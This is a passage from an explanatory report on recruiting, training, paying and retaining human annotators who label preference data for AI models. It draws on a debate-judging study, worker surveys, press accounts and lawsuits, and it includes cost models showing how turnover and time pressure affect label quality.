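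A lab can keep most of the benefit by asking annotators to record their choice both before and after discussing it, and saving both answers. The second label is better when an annotator changes their choice because they had misread the post, but the first still records what they thought if they change it because a researcher prefers accuracy to coverage.

### Training judges on questions with known answers

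In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) could check their judges' accuracy as well as their agreement. The judges answered questions about stories they were not allowed to read. In the main format, two language models argued for different answers and supported them with quotes from the story, which software checked against the text.

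Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges and paid them $35 an hour throughout. In the first week, each judge answered 24 easy questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer after each one. In the second week, they answered 24 hard questions about science-fiction stories without seeing the answers. The researchers then removed the quarter of judges who agreed least with the consensus and anyone whose written explanations they rated low, leaving 21.

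They chose not to select judges by accuracy because they wanted a method that would still work when nobody knows the right answers. When they later ranked the judges by accuracy, the order was nearly the same as when ranked by agreement. This is encouraging, but the questions favored that result, because Khan and colleagues had chosen only those that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. When most judges tend toward the right answer, agreeing with the majority is almost the same as being right. If most judges shared a mistake, selecting by agreement would remove those who had avoided it. An earlier study of summary ratings found no sign that workers who agreed more were also more accurate.

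The training also led many judges to believe, wrongly, that the best strategy was to be as confident as possible. Judges had to give a probability for each answer, and during training they saw a score meant to reward honest confidence. In a common version of this scoring rule, someone who states a confidence of $p$ scores $1-(1-p)^2$ if they are right and $1-p^2$ if they are wrong. A judge who is right 70% of the time and says so averages 0.79, while one who claims 95%, the highest confidence the study allowed, averages 0.73. The researchers removed the score, explained what they wanted, and had everyone spend an hour or two on an online game that trains people to match their confidence to their accuracy.

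The judges' later results suggest when argument helps people find the truth. They were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, 78% after questioning a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 60% with only the question and the possible answers. They did best when they heard both sides, with evidence they could trust. A call on which an annotator and a researcher both defend their choices with the post in front of them is more like the debate than a message giving only the researcher's choice and reason, which is closer to hearing from the single model. The comparison is loose, since the judges were not defending choices of their own, and it applies only to questions with a right answer.

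Every judge in the study went through the training, so the results can't show how much it contributed. A lab could find out by training a random half of its new annotators and giving everyone the same test, with some comparisons where one response contains a factual mistake and others that are matters of taste. If training improves accuracy, the trained half should catch more of the mistakes. If they also agree more on matters of taste, they have taken on the researchers' preferences.

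## How do long programs keep good annotators?

The limited evidence on what keeps annotators points mostly to steady work, pay that covers all their hours, and supervisors who answer questions. By 2026, many vendors offered little of this, and some projects ended within days.

When an annotator leaves, the lab or its vendor has to test and train a replacement. The program also loses what that person had learned about hard cases, such as how much a missing detail should count against an otherwise accurate summary. Keeping people has a drawback too, because the longer a small group stays, the more its habits shape the data.

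### What a replacement costs

Suppose a lab pays applicants $20 for a one-hour test, one in ten passes, and reviewing each test costs another $15. Finding one annotator then costs $350. Twenty paid hours of training add $400, for a total of $750. With $t$ hours of testing, hourly pay $w$, review cost $r$, pass rate $y$ and $h$ hours of training, the cost per admitted annotator is

$$C = \frac{tw + r}{y} + hw$$

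How much this matters depends on how long the person stays. The table assumes 20 hours of labeling a week after training:

| Time on the project | Hours of labeling | Hiring and training cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 40 | $18.75 |
| 3 months | 260 | $2.88 |
| 1 year | 1,040 | $0.72 |

An annotator who leaves after two weeks costs the lab almost twice their pay for each hour worked, while one who stays a year costs less than 4% extra. A raise of $1 an hour would pay for itself if it kept people for six months instead of three, since the cost per hour would fall by $1.44. The same raise would not pay for itself if it kept them for two years instead of one, which saves only 36 cents an hour. Spending on retention therefore saves the most in the first few months.

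Specialists cost more to replace. Malone (2026) reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that platforms are recruiting professionals at $100 an hour or more. At $100 an hour, the same ten tests and 20 hours of training would cost $3,000, not including the cost of reviewing answers.

The calculation changes if tests and training are unpaid. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA, a union for Google's staff and contractors, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers. About 53% said they weren't paid for qualification tests, and 26% said they weren't paid for training. In the example, a vendor that paid for neither would spend only $150 per new annotator. The applicants would spend ten unpaid hours on tests, and the one who passed would spend another 20 on training. The same $1 raise would then save the vendor 29 cents an hour, so the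 vendor would have little financial reason to keep annotators, though the lab would still lose their experience when they left.

### Pay and time limits

Anthropic's 2022 experience suggests that hourly pay produces better conversations than pay per task. But its two groups of workers came from different sites and were selected differently, so pay may not explain the whole difference.

Pay per task also affects who stays. Suppose a comparison pays $5. An annotator who reads both answers carefully in 20 minutes earns $15 an hour, while one who skims them in 10 minutes earns $30. If other work pays $20 an hour, the careful annotator leaves and the fast one stays. Gold items would catch the fast annotator only if skimming led to wrong answers on them.

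Time limits can turn hourly pay into pay per task. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, about 69% of workers had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those thought the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker at Telus, a vendor that supplies raters to Google, said a video review with a five-minute allowance paid for five minutes even if it took ten. At the $14 an hour that other Telus workers reported, a worker who took ten minutes would earn $7 an hour, below the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

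A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs almost five minutes just to read two 600-word answers once. On some projects, a task that ran past its maximum time expired and paid nothing.

More than 60% of respondents said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because they had too little time, and a third said they did so every week. If annotators skip the longest comparisons, or leave them to the fastest readers, those comparisons will get fewer or worse labels.

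### Steady work and contact

The most positive evidence comes from InstructGPT's annotators, who had full-time work and direct contact with the researchers. The 19 who answered OpenAI's demographic survey also rated the job itself:

| Statement | Strongly agreed | Agreed | Neither | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions made the task clear | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The task was enjoyable and engaging | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
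| The task was repetitive | 0 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| The pay was fair | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Overall, I'm glad I did this task | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Of those who answered, 15 people (78.9%) strongly agreed that they were glad to have done the task. But more than half of the roughly 40 annotators did not reply, and people who enjoyed a job may be more willing to fill in their employer's survey. If none of the people who didn't reply were glad, the overall rate would be just under half. The survey also measured satisfaction rather than whether annotators stayed.

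Respondents said they appreciated how helpful and communicative the researchers were. This fits the experience of the contractor who spent two years on a Yandex project. Bianet reports that Yandex pays experts much less than Mercor or Outlier but has a reputation for stability and strong team leaders. The contractor whose lab cut task times partway through her project left after a little over two months. That project also withheld pay for work that ran over time, and some team leads had put "No DMs!" on their profiles. The contractor who earned less stayed much longer, but two people are too few to compare employers.

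Specialists often do annotation alongside another job. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, earns as much from 20 hours a week of writing tasks for Mercor as from 40 hours at her school job, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*. An automotive journalist who had lost his job told Mint that the work was challenging and had improved his writing. Good pay and interesting work evidently keep some people, though several contractors said they had few other options.

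### What the 2025 survey found

The union piloted the survey with its own members, then recruited respondents through social media and worker networks between April and July 2025 (Alphabet Workers Union (2025)). People with complaints were probably more likely to answer, and respondents' jobs included preference comparison, search rating, and content moderation. The survey is therefore better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are among preference annotators.

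Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and worked a median of 29 paid hours a week. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% were paid anything for that time. Someone with the median pay and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would average $11.76 an hour over all 37 hours.

About 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those got no pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker lost access for three months over an alleged breach of community guidelines, until a manager who liked their work got them reinstated. The worker suspected that an automated flag caused the suspension. If so, nobody had checked the flag, and the project went three months without an annotator its manager valued.

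Some workers stayed but could not use what they had learned. A GlobalLogic worker on Google projects had become good at judging a model's accuracy and tone, but then the company changed her tasks without warning. She now did different work every day, little of it related to those skills. Another worker, who had a doctorate, said many people who had been promised raises were the first to lose their jobs. If experienced annotators cost more and the vendor cuts the most expensive people first, it loses the people it has spent the most on training.

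The survey's median tenure of one year may make the workforce look more stable than it is. If a vendor hires ten people a month who leave after two weeks and one who stays for two years, about 24 of its 29 workers on any given day will be long-term staff. The median worker will have been there for around ten months, even though ten of every 11 people the vendor hires leave within two weeks. A vendor could avoid this mistake by tracking how long everyone it hired in a given month stays.

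Many people value the work because they can do it from home and set their own hours. About a third of respondents reported a disability, and some had caring responsibilities that ruled out an ordinary workplace. For them, flexibility is a strong reason to stay even when the pay is poor, so their staying isn't reliable evidence that the project is well run.

### Projects that end without notice

Annotators can't stay when their project is cancelled. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes Katya, a pseudonymous writer whom Mercor hired to write questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced its cancellation. She had been saving her earnings for a rental deposit.

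Mercor soon offered Katya another project, judging how well a chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. The offer arrived on a Sunday evening and gave her 45 minutes to sign the contract and join an online training session. After losing the first project so suddenly, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Short projects give annotators a reason to work as many hours as possible at the start, when they know least about the task.

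The screenwriter Ruth Fowler got and lost jobs on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, according to Longreads (2026). Mercor responded that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change", and other companies said much the same. Fowler's experience was not unusual. Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of workers for The Verge, and one of them, also a screenwriter, called the work "the gig economy to the very extreme" (Longreads).

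In November 2025, contractors accused Mercor of dismissing them and then offering them work on another project at a much lower hourly rate, according to Futurism. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, describes what appears to be the same case. It says the original project, Musen, had about 5,000 people, and that Mercor defended the lower rate by promising "steadier task volumes" and a higher limit on weekly hours.

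Mercor's defense could be reasonable if the new project reduced unpaid waiting. Someone who works 20 hours at $25 an hour and waits another eight without pay makes about $17.90 per hour at the computer. If they instead work 30 hours at $18 an hour with no waiting, they make slightly more per hour and $40 more a week. But the pay cut is immediate, and the worker has only the company's promise that the work will be steadier.

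In 2024, Google contractors at Accenture who write and edit help content won a union contract that guarantees 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks' severance pay, and bans software that tracks keystrokes and mouse movements. Such terms would be expensive for a vendor whose client can cancel overnight, but the lab could make them affordable by agreeing to give the vendor 30 days' notice too.

### Contractors or employees

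Plaintiffs in several lawsuits argue that vendors treat annotators as employees but hire them as independent contractors. In the US, contractors generally have no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or workers' compensation insurance. In the union's survey, 56% of contractors reported unpaid training, compared with 10% of full-time employees.

Besides the cases against Scale, Surge and Mercor, *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) describes a proposed class action of July 2026 in a California federal court. The plaintiffs accuse a company that recruits AI trainers of misclassifying thousands of college students and others while controlling their assignments, pay and work methods. The court had not yet allowed the plaintiffs to represent the whole group. Scale's April settlement did not establish whether annotators are employees, because settlements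 usually leave the legal question open.

This question affects training as well as pay. Detailed instructions, required onboarding, regular feedback and set hours help make labels consistent, but they also look like the control plaintiffs describe in these lawsuits. A vendor that wants to keep calling its annotators contractors may therefore have a legal reason to supervise them less. Hiring long-term annotators as employees would remove that conflict, though the vendor would have to pay for their waiting and training time.

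### What turnover does to the labels

The argument here that turnover harms labels relies on workers' testimony and reasoning. Suppose new annotators match researchers 65% of the time during their first 40 hours and 73% afterwards. By the earlier margin-over-chance approximation, someone who leaves after 40 hours provides 43% as much information per label as an experienced annotator, while someone who stays for 520 hours provides 95% as much on average. A lab that replaced everyone every two weeks would need more than twice as many labels as one that kept its annotators for 520 hours, though turnover would barely matter if annotators learned the task in an afternoon.

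A lab with good records could check how quickly its annotators improve by comparing the early and late labels of the people who stayed. Comparing new annotators with experienced ones would overstate improvement if weaker annotators leave sooner. Suppose half of 100 new annotators match researchers 65% of the time and half match them 75%. If 40 of the weaker ones leave within three months, the average rises from 70% to about 73% even though nobody has improved.

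Time pressure may do more harm than inexperience. In an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, said supervisors told raters to ask Gemini, Google's AI model, when they didn't know something, instead of spending an hour on research. If raters do this in preference comparisons, the lab pays for human judgments but trains partly on its own model's opinions. Experienced annotators given the same instruction would do no better than new ones.

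Fatigue is another possible problem, because some of the experts vendors advertise are already tired. One hospital doctor works 50 to 60 hours a week on night shifts and about ten more for Mercor on her days off, according to El Cronista. A lab could measure the effect by spreading gold items through each session and comparing accuracy in the first and sixth hours.

Keeping the same annotators also keeps the same tastes in the training data. Suppose 60% of qualified applicants prefer full answers to brief ones. If a lab chooses 30 applicants at random, the chance that this group won't be a majority is about 18%. With 120 people, it is about 2%. A lab that keeps the same 30 for three years trains on whatever mix it first drew, while one that replaces them every nine months will have used 120 people.

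Replacing annotators widens the range of opinion less if every newcomer must pass the same test of agreement with the researchers. A lab could instead keep its experienced group for most of the work and regularly hire a few new people, chosen without that test, to label some of the same comparisons. Where the new people agree with one another but not with the experienced group, the lab should read both groups' explanations. The experienced annotators may know something the newcomers don't, or they may have developed a shared habit, perhaps through labeler drift.
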